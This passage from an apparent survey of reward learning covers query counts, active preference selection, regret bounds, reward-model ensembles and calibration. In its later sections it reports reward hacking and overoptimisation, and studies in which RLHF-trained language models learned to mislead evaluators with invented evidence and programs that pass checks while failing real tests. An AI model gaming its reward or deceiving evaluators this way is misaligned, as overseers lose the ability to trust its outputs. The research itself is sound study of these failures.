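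Threshold counts depend on details unrelated to the questions. In *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke (2019) counted the answered queries a method needed to solve CartPole, a task in which a cart must balance a pole. Tuning the reinforcement learning agent lowered the count for both active and random selection. The count fell again when Clarke tested the agent several times per round instead of once at the end, which gives an erratic agent more chances to pass.

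### Why researchers count queries

The main argument for counting queries is that human time is scarce and computing keeps getting cheaper. Clarke points out that automating a task is pointless if training the system is more work for the person than doing the task. Counts are also easy to reproduce, because another laboratory can run the same simulated user with the same budget, whereas answering times depend on the people, the screen and the length of the clips.

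Query counts compare two methods fairly when both ask the same kind of question, about equally difficult clips, from the same starting point. Active selection often makes the difficulty unequal, because many acquisition functions give high scores to close comparisons.

Suppose the 20 active questions in the example take 12 seconds each and the 27 random ones take 5 seconds each. Active selection then takes 4 minutes of a person's time, and random selection takes 2 minutes 15 seconds. Active selection saves time only if its questions take less than 1.35 times as long to answer as the random ones.

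Errors can also reverse the order. Suppose the counts came from a simulated user who never errs, but real people get 20% of the close comparisons wrong and 5% of the random ones. Asking five people to make each close comparison and taking the majority answer would reduce the error rate to about 6%, if their mistakes are independent. That would take 100 answers, compared with 27 for random selection.

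These figures are invented, but acquisition functions do differ in how hard their questions are. Wilde and colleagues found this when they compared maximum-regret questions with information-gain ones. Reporting only the number of questions counts easy and hard ones as equal effort.

### Steps, settings and other hidden costs

Lee and colleagues used budgets of 500 to 2,000 queries for simulated walking robots and 10,000 or 20,000 for robot arms. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, 20,000 queries would take one person 17 to 28 hours.

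Some methods reduce the number of queries by pre-training the agent before the first one. Clips of random flailing look much alike, so a person's early answers contain little information. PEBBLE, one of the two methods in the benchmark, first lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps without any reward from people, looking for states unlike those it has already visited. This is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot that takes ten steps a second would spend about 17 minutes moving with nobody guiding it. Lee and colleagues gave the competing method the same kind of pre-training to make the comparison fair.

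Tuning can use far more labels than the final run. Lee and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately for each environment. For one method on the robot-arm tasks, they considered four intervals between feedback sessions and five numbers of queries per session. Trying each of the 20 combinations once with a budget of 10,000 queries would take 200,000 labels. A simulated teacher provides these without human effort, but someone teaching a robot a new task has no simulated teacher for it.

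### Fifteen labels in a maze

Shin and colleagues report that 10 to 15 preference queries can produce a policy about as good as one trained on the true reward. Their method learns entirely from recordings. In the maze tasks, the recording contains a million transitions of a ball travelling between random targets, and the method must learn a reward for reaching one particular target. It starts with five random pairs of clips, then adds one pair per round, chosen because seven reward networks disagree on it. It then labels every recorded transition with the learned reward and trains a policy on the labelled data.

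The headline count includes the five warm-up labels, since the total is 10 labels after five rounds and 15 after ten. It leaves out the million unlabelled transitions, which supply both the clips and the policy's training data. The count is for simple mazes. For HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, the method started with 50 pairs and added ten per round, so ten rounds took 150 labels.

All these labels came from an oracle, a simulated user that always picks the clip with the higher true return. These are the scores in the two mazes, scaled so that 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward and 0 matches a random policy. AWR and CQL are algorithms for training a policy from recorded data.

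| Maze | Policy training | Random questions | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | AWR | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium | AWR | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Small | CQL | 87.0 | 54.8 | 100.4 |
| Medium | CQL | 41.1 | 33.1 | 115.4 |

With AWR, asking about disagreements beats random questions by about 15 points in both mazes. With CQL, it does worse than random questions in both, and information gain does best of the three. Every rule uses the same number of labels, so the label count can't explain these differences.

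Each score averages only three runs. Shin and colleagues also report the AWR results using an average that gives less weight to the best and worst runs, which shrinks the advantage of disagreement to 7 points in the small maze and less than 1 point in the medium one.

Tuning affected the results for HalfCheetah as well. Asking 5, 10 or 20 questions per round gave scores of 31.1, 41.6 and 32.5, so going from 10 to 20 made the policy worse. Shin and colleagues think this happened because they had tuned other settings for 10 questions per round.

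### What the six participants did

Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which six people taught the ball a target in the medium maze. The reward networks couldn't retrain quickly enough between questions, so each participant answered 100 random questions in advance. Each query rule then selected 15 of those labelled pairs. A policy trained on the true reward scored 134.6 on the same unscaled measure.

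| Source of the 15 labels | Random selection | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One participant's 100 answers, average of six | 119.75 | 117.25 |
| All 600 answers together | 122.5 | 122.6 |

Active selection used 15 labels but required 100 answers from each person. Random selection would have needed only 15 answers per person, and it scored slightly higher on average. With all 600 answers pooled, the two methods tied.

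Shin and colleagues suggest that active selection works better with a larger pool, because 100 pairs may include few that are especially informative. This is plausible, since the simulated runs could draw on the whole recording. A faster system could also choose from unlabelled clips, so that only 15 questions need answering. The pilot doesn't test either possibility, and six people in one maze are too few to show which rule is better.

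The human labels worked well. On the scale used for the oracle results, the participants averaged about 83 for random selection and 81 for disagreement, compared with 72 and 86 for the oracle. The participants also taught the ball to circle an open maze anticlockwise, a behaviour that no clip in the recording showed in full.

### Teachers who err, skip and tie

The number of queries an oracle has to answer may not predict how many a less consistent person would have to answer. The B-Pref benchmark of Lee and colleagues tests this by fixing the number of queries and varying the simulated teacher. Its main score is the agent's return divided by the return of an agent trained on the true reward.

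The teachers that skip poor clips or call near-ties equal use a threshold of a tenth of the reward the agent currently earns, on average, over the length of a clip, so the threshold rises as the agent improves. If the agent earns 500 in 1,000 steps, it averages 25 per 50-step clip, and the threshold is 2.5. One teacher skips the question if both clips earn less than the threshold, and the other answers "equal" if the clips' rewards differ by less than that. The short-sighted teacher gives each step 10% less weight than the next, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip get about two thirds of the weight.

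Changing the teacher had large effects at the same query budget. On the four-legged robot, a hard task, teachers who skipped queries or declared ties produced better agents than the oracle, who always had to choose. Both methods tested often did badly with teachers who gave wrong answers. PEBBLE beat the other method in most environments, but its results with the oracle did not guarantee good results with an error-prone teacher.

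Lee and colleagues also compared query rules on the four-legged robot. Rules that selected uncertain comparisons led to higher returns than random selection, while rules that selected a wide variety of clips did not. The uncertain comparisons also received more "equal" answers. The reward model can learn from these ties, but people may need longer to decide that two clips are equally good, and a query count doesn't include the extra time.

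### When a noisier teacher helps

Mistakes don't always make an answer less useful, because noisy comparisons carry information about the size of a difference in reward. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, show that a robot can therefore sometimes learn more by asking a less reliable teacher. Suppose a robot knows that the first of two options is better, but not whether the difference in reward is 0.5 or 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, teachers would choose the better option this often:

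| Teacher | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy, $\beta = 0.1$ | 51% | 57% |
| Moderately noisy, $\beta = 1$ | 62% | 95% |
| Very reliable, $\beta = 10$ | 99% | 100% |

In 20 answers, the moderately noisy teacher would make about eight mistakes if the difference is small and one if it is large. The very reliable teacher would almost certainly make none in either case, so those answers wouldn't help the robot tell whether the difference is small or large.

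The most informative teacher depends on what the robot already believes. A reliable teacher helps more if the robot is unsure which option is better, or if its beliefs about the difference are very spread out. A noisier teacher becomes more useful once the robot is fairly sure of the order and has to learn the size of the difference. Discounting answers by their error rate, as in the example with five people per question, therefore makes sense early on but can be wrong later.

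Barnett and colleagues simulated restaurant recommendations that depended on cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant was vegan-friendly. They used 21 teachers, whose reliability $\beta$ ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, asking the most informative teacher each time led to more accurate reward weights than always asking the most reliable one. The teachers chosen as most informative were noisier later in learning.

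The robot has to know each teacher's $\beta$, as with any inference of scale from noisy answers. The result also assumes that all the teachers have the same preferences, which is doubtful for restaurants.

### When choosing questions saves labels

Christiano and colleagues found that active selection helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and Clarke tried to explain why. On CartPole, information gain needed about as many labels as random selection. Trying other acquisition functions and another way of estimating uncertainty did not help. Selecting ten questions at a time made the results worse, probably because the questions overlapped.

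Clarke's explanation is that CartPole is too easy. After tuning, random selection and information gain both solved it with around 30 labels, but Clarke thinks the uncertainty estimates used to choose questions are unreliable until there are about 50, so the task is solved before they become useful. When Clarke filled half the pool with copies of a single question, random selection wasted labels on the copies, while information gain was hardly affected.

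Active selection did reduce the number of labels needed in a small gridworld with a goal and a lava cell. About 95% of the one-step clips had zero reward, so roughly nine out of ten random pairs compared two zero-reward clips. Choosing pairs by information gain could find the few that mattered. But if the agent never reaches the goal, the pool contains no clips of success for any selection rule to find. The gridworld results come from three runs, and Clarke warns that they may not carry over to more complex tasks.

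### Choosing comparisons for language models

The pool for a language model is much larger, because the model can generate as many responses as developers want to compare. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested eight selection rules on two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The best two rules come from the classical statistics of experimental design. They describe each response by the features in the last hidden layer of the reward model and calculate the Fisher information of a batch of comparisons:

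$$\mathcal I = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(\Phi_{i,1}-\Phi_{i,2})(\Phi_{i,1}-\Phi_{i,2})^\top$$

Here $\Phi_{i,1}$ and $\Phi_{i,2}$ are the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first. The D-optimal rule selects the batch with the largest determinant of $\mathcal I$, which requires comparisons that differ from one another in many features. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ gives more weight to comparisons with predicted probabilities near 50%. A comparison with a predicted probability of 90% gets 36% of the weight of an even one.

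Shen and colleagues found that the D-optimal rule and a variant that also takes past comparisons into account produced the best reward models for a given number of labels, with the least variation between runs. They measured how well each reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top-ranked response was. Both rules did better with smaller batches. Collecting 10,000 labels in batches of 125 instead of 1,000 means retraining the reward model 80 times instead of 10, but the reward models in this study were small enough to retrain in minutes.

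The study used existing reward models as annotators, so it counted labels rather than measuring human effort. It also found that comparing responses to different prompts usually made learning more efficient. That gain may not hold for human effort, because a reward model can score a poem and tax advice on the same scale, but a person may struggle to say which response is better. Close comparisons are also no harder for a reward model than obvious ones.

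Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the language model keeps generating new responses for comparison as it trains. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, with several AI judges as annotators. Models trained with active selection didn't consistently win more comparisons against the starting model than those trained with random selection, and each cycle of selection and updating took about 20 times as long. They suggest that the model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from random pairs.

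The two studies are compatible because Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, which picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Shen and colleagues had found that choosing pairs by largest predicted difference did worse than the D-optimal rules. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also reports consistent gains from a new rule, both in reward-model accuracy and in best-of-$n$ sampling, and proves a bound on the number of labels it needs.

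In Oh and colleagues' experiments, active selection had one clear advantage that their main measure did not capture. When they trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless with a safety-specific judge, random selection lowered its scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average hardly changed. The advantage was much smaller for the other models, and win rates against the starting model could rise even as general ability fell.

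Using 20 times the computing time is hard to justify when an AI judge provides the labels, but could be reasonable when each label takes an expert several minutes. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Oh and colleagues measured how long people would take to answer the questions their rules selected.

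## Confidence bounds, ensembles and calibration

A query count shows how many answers a method used, but deciding when the robot has enough answers depends on how far people can trust what it has learned. Papers use "confidence" to mean three things, and a method can do well on one and badly on the others. The three are an upper bound on regret, agreement among several reward models, and the match between predicted probabilities and people's actual choices.

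### Regret bounds from a posterior

Nobody can calculate a robot's regret without the true reward, but a posterior supplies candidates for it. For each candidate, the robot can work out how much return its policy would lose if that candidate were the true reward. Together with the candidates' probabilities, these losses form a distribution over regret. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise this distribution by its value-at-risk, a measure from finance. The value-at-risk at level $\alpha$ is the smallest number that regret stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$:

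$$\nu_\alpha = \inf\{z : P(\text{regret} \le z \mid \mathcal D) \ge \alpha\}$$

These are the bounds in the two buildings:

| Posterior | Building | Route taken | Possible regrets | 90% bound | 95% bound | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | One | A | 0 (certain) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread | Two | E | 0 (67%), 10 (33%) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Concentrated | One | C | 0 (90%), 1 (2.5%), 10 (7.5%) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
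| Concentrated | Two | E | 0 (95%), 10 (5%) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With the concentrated posterior in building one, the robot takes C, the best route under R4. R4 has 90% of the probability, so the 90% bound is 0. The robot loses 1 under R3 and 10 under R1 and R2, so the 95% bound is 10, which is the true regret. In building two, even the 95% bound is 0, although the robot loses 10.

Value-at-risk ignores the size of any loss beyond the chosen level. Brown and Niekum mention an alternative, conditional value-at-risk, which averages the losses in the worst cases. For the concentrated posterior in building one, the worst 10% of cases have an average loss of 7.75, a much better warning than a bound of 0. But this measure also relies on the posterior. In the earlier pleasant-courtyard example, ten misleading answers raised R4's probability to 99.9%. After that, even the 99% bound in building one is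 0, and the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is at most 1.

The "probably approximately correct" (PAC) criterion sets a target for the same distribution. A policy meets it if its regret is at most $\epsilon$ ("approximately correct") with probability at least $1-\delta$ ("probably"). Bajgar and colleagues take this probability from the posterior, so the criterion requires the value-at-risk at level $1-\delta$ to be at most $\epsilon$. Route C in building one meets it with $\epsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.1$. In their 10 by 10 gridworlds, the query rule that reached zero regret by step 50 had also met the criterion by then, with $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, but the learner knew the expert's $\beta$.

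*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a PAC guarantee that requires an accurate estimate of the whole set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, rather than a bound on regret.

### How often the bounds hold

Brown and Niekum's method takes any policy and a set of demonstrations and works as follows:

1. Draw many rewards from the posterior, with weights whose absolute values sum to 1, so that the regrets share a scale.
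2. For each reward, calculate how much return the policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward.
3. Sort the losses and read off the one at the chosen level, moved up slightly to allow for sampling error.

With 1,000 draws, the 95th percentile would be the 950th smallest loss, but the method uses the 961st to allow for sampling error. This margin does not account for a wrong posterior.

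They tested the bounds on 200 random gridworlds with perfect demonstrations, and compared them with an older bound that makes no use of a posterior:

| Bound | After 1 demonstration | After 5 | After 9 | Worlds in which it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% value-at-risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% value-at-risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Older bound | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

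The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. Coverage (how often a bound holds) means little without tightness, because a bound that is large enough always holds. The new bounds do well on both measures.

The coverage test was easy, though. Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards at random, much as their uniform prior assumes, and the demonstrator was as reliable as the method assumes. When the prior and the human model are both right, Bayes' rule implies that a 95% bound will hold in at least 95% of worlds on average. The result therefore confirms that the sampling works, but it is little evidence that the bound would hold for people who don't fit the model.

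A second experiment does test a wrong assumption. The demonstrator now took a random action 20% of the time, and the researchers varied the $\beta$ that the method assumed. The bounds were highly accurate for values above 1 and up to 10, but they often fell below the true regret at $\beta = 50$, which is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier papers had used for expert demonstrations. A higher $\beta$ also makes the bounds tighter, so choosing it by tightness alone would produce bounds that fail.

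The bounds can still be useful for ranking policies. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum used the method to evaluate three policies from one demonstration of safe driving. The policy that never hit another car had a bound of 0.85, the one that ignored other cars had 1.09, and the one that tried to hit them had 2.44. A simpler bound, based on how often features occurred under each policy, ranked the safe policy last because it kept to the right-hand lane more than the demonstrator did.

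### Deciding when demonstrations suffice

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the bound as a stopping rule. The robot asks for demonstrations until its 95% bound on normalised regret is below a threshold that the person chooses. Normalised regret is the regret divided by what a random policy would lose, so 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than acting at random. (Route C in building one scores 2.5, because choosing at random would lose only 4.)

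They compared this rule with two simpler ones in four simulated tasks. One stops when the policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations. It often stopped too early, because a policy can also stay the same when the last few demonstrations only repeat what the robot had already learned. The other stops when the policy reproduces a set of held-out demonstrations. It was about as accurate as the regret bound at identifying when the robot had enough demonstrations, but in the gridworld and driving tasks the regret bound needed at least 25% fewer of them.

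The simulated demonstrations were optimal. Trinh and colleagues also tried replacing some with suboptimal ones. When up to about 20% were suboptimal, the robot wrongly declared that it had seen enough demonstrations in fewer than 5% of cases. The rate kept rising as the suboptimal share grew.

Eleven people also taught the robot in two of the tasks, with a threshold of 0.3:

| Stopping rule | States demonstrated, gridworld | Rating out of 5 | States demonstrated, driving | Rating out of 5 |
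|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bound | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Unchanged policy | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Held-out demonstrations | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The participants rated how well the final policy matched their demonstrations and the reward they had in mind. These ratings did not differ significantly, but the reduction in the number of demonstrations was statistically significant. About 14% of the gridworld demonstrations and 8% of the driving ones were suboptimal, within the range that the method had tolerated in simulation. This is encouraging, though random slips in a small grid are a milder form of human error than making the same mistake every time.

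The robot can also use the bound to choose where to ask for demonstrations. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposed asking where the value-at-risk is highest. When Trinh and colleagues added this rule, the robot needed about 13% fewer states, with no loss of accuracy.

### Disagreement in an ensemble

Sampling rewards this way is impractical for large neural networks, so researchers usually train an ensemble of reward models and use the spread of their scores to estimate uncertainty. An optimiser can then avoid outputs whose scores vary widely between models.

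Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining five models. They took the mean, the lowest reward, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Here is what each gives for three invented responses, with half the variance subtracted in the last column:

| Response | Five learned rewards | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
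|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad, one model wrong | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad, all models wrong | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If one of the five models is wrong, the mean still scores the bad response higher, but the two cautious rules score the good one higher. If all five are wrong in the same way, every rule scores the bad response higher and the variance is zero.

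In their experiments, a reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled the comparisons. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-$n$ sampling, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, even with 12,500 responses per prompt, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which greatly reduced performance.

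Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance during PPO training. When the policy optimised the mean, the variance grew to two or three times its starting value, or more, so the policy was moving towards outputs on which the models disagreed. With noisy labels and a variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%. Low variance at the end of a penalised run is weak evidence that the rewards are right, because training has selected for it. Some overoptimisation remained without the KL penalty, probably because the models shared some errors.

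### Why the models share errors

Coste and colleagues trained all five models on the same data, starting from the same pretrained language model. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the initial values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. If the labels favour long answers, all five models can learn to favour them. If the pretrained model represents a confident wrong answer and a correct one in nearly the same way, all five will have difficulty separating them.

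Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much it matters whether reward models start from the same pretrained model. They pretrained the same language model five times with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each pretrained model. For each task and model size, this gave 25 reward models with almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. On a summarisation task, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

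The models differed much more once an optimiser was involved. Eisenstein and colleagues let one reward model pick the best of several responses and had the others score its choices. Models from the same pretraining run as the first gave these choices higher scores than models from other runs did. An ensemble whose members share a pretraining run therefore understates uncertainty. Given 16 responses, two reward models from different runs scored different ones highest more than half the time. Reinforcement learning reduced agreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty.

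Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs led to better policies than ensembles from a single run, and both beat individual reward models. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the learned reward to score highly. Policies trained for factual summaries made them too short, policies trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. The ensemble members agreed on these outputs because they all made similar errors.

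The two studies differ in what they could detect. Coste and colleagues treated one reward model's judgments as the truth, so if that model favoured wordy answers, learning to favour them would have counted as success. Eisenstein and colleagues used human-labelled data for the dialogue and summary-quality tasks, and examined what the policies wrote. Their more cautious conclusion is the better guide for learning from people.

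Disagreement between reward models can also be meaningless. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so one model might score two responses to a prompt 1 and 0 while another scores them 11 and 10. The models make identical predictions, but their scores for each response differ by 10. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a training penalty that keeps the two rewards in each pair centred on zero.

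Five full reward models take a lot of memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites this as its reason for seeking an uncertainty estimate that works with a single trained model. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ensembles that need less of both, including several output layers on one shared network and small trainable adapters (LoRA) inside it. In one comparison it cites, the adapters were more effective against reward hacking than separate output layers. That fits the explanation of shared errors, since the outputs of models that share almost everything can't differ much. By contrast, in the gridworld where an ensemble fixed relearning, the networks were trained on resampled data and made errors in different places.

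### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the stated events occur. To check the preference probabilities it implies under the Bradley–Terry model, researchers sort the predictions into $M$ bins $B_m$ and calculate the expected calibration error over all $n$ predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{observed frequency in } B_m - \text{mean prediction in } B_m\big|$$

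Suppose 200 of 1,000 predictions fall in the 80–90% bin, with a mean predicted probability of 85%. If people chose the predicted response in 150 of these cases, the observed frequency is 75% and the gap is 0.10. The bin holds a fifth of the predictions, so it adds 0.02 to the expected calibration error.

Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. A model that gives every response the same reward predicts a 50% chance that the first response in any comparison is preferred. If the test counts each comparison in both directions, the first response is preferred exactly half the time, so the calibration error is zero even though the model is useless. Conversely, doubling every reward leaves ranking accuracy unchanged but raises a 73% prediction to 88%. Doubling also weakens any KL penalty used in training, because the penalty becomes smaller relative to the rewards.

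### Confident predictions that are wrong

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods that give each response an interval of plausible rewards instead of a single number. It counts a prediction about which of two responses is better as confident if their intervals don't overlap. Suppose the preferred response has a reward of 2 and the rejected one a reward of 1. With a margin of 0.4 either way, the intervals run from 1.6 to 2.4 and from 0.6 to 1.4, so the prediction is confident and true. With a margin of 0.6, the intervals overlap, so the prediction is true but unconfident.

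The main score rewards confident true predictions (CT) and penalises confident false ones (CF). With $w$ for the ranking accuracy and both rates as shares of all comparisons, it is

$$\text{RS} = \frac{\text{CT}}{w + 0.2\,(1-w)} - \frac{\text{CF}}{(1-w) + 0.2\,w}$$

If a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, 60 of those confidently, and makes 5 confident errors, it scores 0.71 − 0.14 = 0.57. At this accuracy, one more confident error cancels the gain from more than two confident correct predictions. The paper also measures a calibration error for the bounds, which increases only when the observed frequency falls outside them. Very wide bounds easily keep this error low, so it should be read alongside the first score.

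The comparison covers four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters
- a policy trained with DPO, whose implied reward varies as the method randomly switches off parts of the network
- a single linear output layer with an approximate posterior over its weights

The researchers trained these methods on three preference datasets and tested them on the original RewardBench. The linear layer scored best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. Model size and initialisation mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million preference pairs, than when it was a general-purpose model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to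 overconfidence.

The rates of confident predictions depend on how wide the researchers make the intervals. They used two standard deviations for the ensemble of small networks and half a standard deviation for the linear layer, so the ranking of methods partly reflects these settings. They left out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates in isolation, so the results don't show whether a method with a high score protects a policy from reward hacking.

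### Calibration and benchmark scores

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where each model scores four responses. They converted the scores into each response's probability of being the best, so scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Well-calibrated models tended to have high benchmark scores, but a model can do well on one measure and not the other.

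The relationship was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that this is because safety is a matter of degree, while one small slip makes a mathematical answer wrong, which leaves fewer differences in quality for a model's confidence to reflect. They leave the effect of miscalibration on trained policies to future work, though Wen and colleagues' results suggest that calibration is a poor predictor of how those policies perform.

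Thies and colleagues also prove that good calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee good calibration on longer rankings. In their example, all six orders of three items are equally likely, but a model gives probability 1/3 to each of two opposite orders and 1/12 to each of the other four. Every pairwise prediction is 50%, which is correct. But the model gives the item in the middle of the two favoured orders only a 17% chance of being best, when the real chance is 33%. A pairwise test would miss this error, which matters for best-of-$n$ sampling because that method depends on which response is best.

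### Confidence in outputs that an optimiser finds

Expected calibration error weights each kind of comparison by how often it occurs in the test data, but an optimiser can move a policy to outputs that hardly occur there. In the earlier example of a language model with three possible responses, the learned reward overrates a nonsense response that makes up 0.1% of outputs before training. The learned reward implies a 73% chance that a person prefers nonsense to the good response, while the true reward implies 27%. Only 0.4% of pairs of different responses include nonsense, so this mistake adds at most 0.002 to the calibration error. After training, the policy produces only nonsense, and the calibration error on comparisons between nonsense and the good response is 0.46.

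If responses with a given learned reward always had that same true reward on average, the learned reward would still be right on average for the highest-scoring of several independent responses to a prompt. But this has to hold at the highest scores, where there is least data. The best of 1,000 responses typically comes from the top 0.1% of scores, and a test set of 3,000 sampled responses contains about three of those. Reinforcement learning can move even further from the test data.

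A confidence measure for use in optimisation therefore needs testing on outputs that an optimiser has found. Researchers could collect fresh human labels for a policy's ordinary responses, for best-of-16 and best-of-1,000 choices, and for policies trained with weaker and weaker KL penalties. They could then calculate the calibration error and the rate of confident errors for each group. The labels should not come from a model that shares the reward models' training data. Eisenstein and colleagues took a step in this direction by also judging their policies with a language model that had not seen the preference data. If developers plan to penalise disagreement during training, the test has to include policies trained with that penalty, since these are the most likely to produce outputs on which all the models agree and are wrong.

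The equivalent test for regret bounds is coverage when the demonstrator departs systematically from the human model and the method has to estimate $\beta$ itself. The test should also use the environments where the robot will work. With the spread posterior, for example, a 95% regret bound of 0 is correct in building one, but the bound in building two is 10.

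## Judging a learned reward when no true reward is known

Regret and reward distances require a true reward, which researchers don't have outside simulations. They can instead ask people whether they approve of the trained policy, compare the learned reward's ranking of behaviours with a person's, or inspect the reward function itself.

### Asking people to judge the trained policy

The most common substitute is to train a policy on the learned reward and ask people how well it behaves, as with Chatbot Arena votes or the human-judged Minecraft tasks in the next section. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training and evaluation will tend to fail in the same ways, because the reward model also learned from people's approval.

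A simple model shows why. Suppose evaluators score output $y$ at $R(y) + b(y)$, where $R$ is the true reward and $b$ is a bias they share. A reward model fitted to their scores learns

$$\hat R(y) = R(y) + b(y) + e(y)$$

where $e$ is the reward model's own error. An optimiser looks for outputs with a high total, so it favours those with a large $b$ or a large $e$. When new evaluators judge the resulting policy, their scores include $b$ but not $e$. They will reject nonsense that only the reward model scored highly, but they will approve of outputs that exploit the bias they share with the first group.

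Casper and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using people's judgments of flat images. It learned instead to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. Asking more people to judge the same images would not have revealed the problem.

In another of their examples, action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 10, but people overlook B's value 60% of the time and think it is worth nothing. They will prefer A in 60% of comparisons, so a method that follows the majority will choose A. If a second group then compares a policy that does A with one that does B, 60% of them will also prefer A.

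### Wrong answers that people accept

Researchers need tasks with known answers to measure how far approval can depart from the truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the data set's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

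They trained 7-billion-parameter language models with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, a task-specific one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had found that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

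Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training, and both earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
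| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which problems the model could solve don't affect it. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing between the two answers.

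The outputs had become harder to judge after training. Arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing, while wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. One program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the data set's tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes for answers from both models and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

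As a check, Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Correctness then improved, and the models' wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### A replication with the missing text restored

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), argue that the training set-up greatly exaggerated the effect. They reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward model and the original code, and again the learned reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

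The code had cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't check it because they weren't given the passages. Training could therefore improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded.

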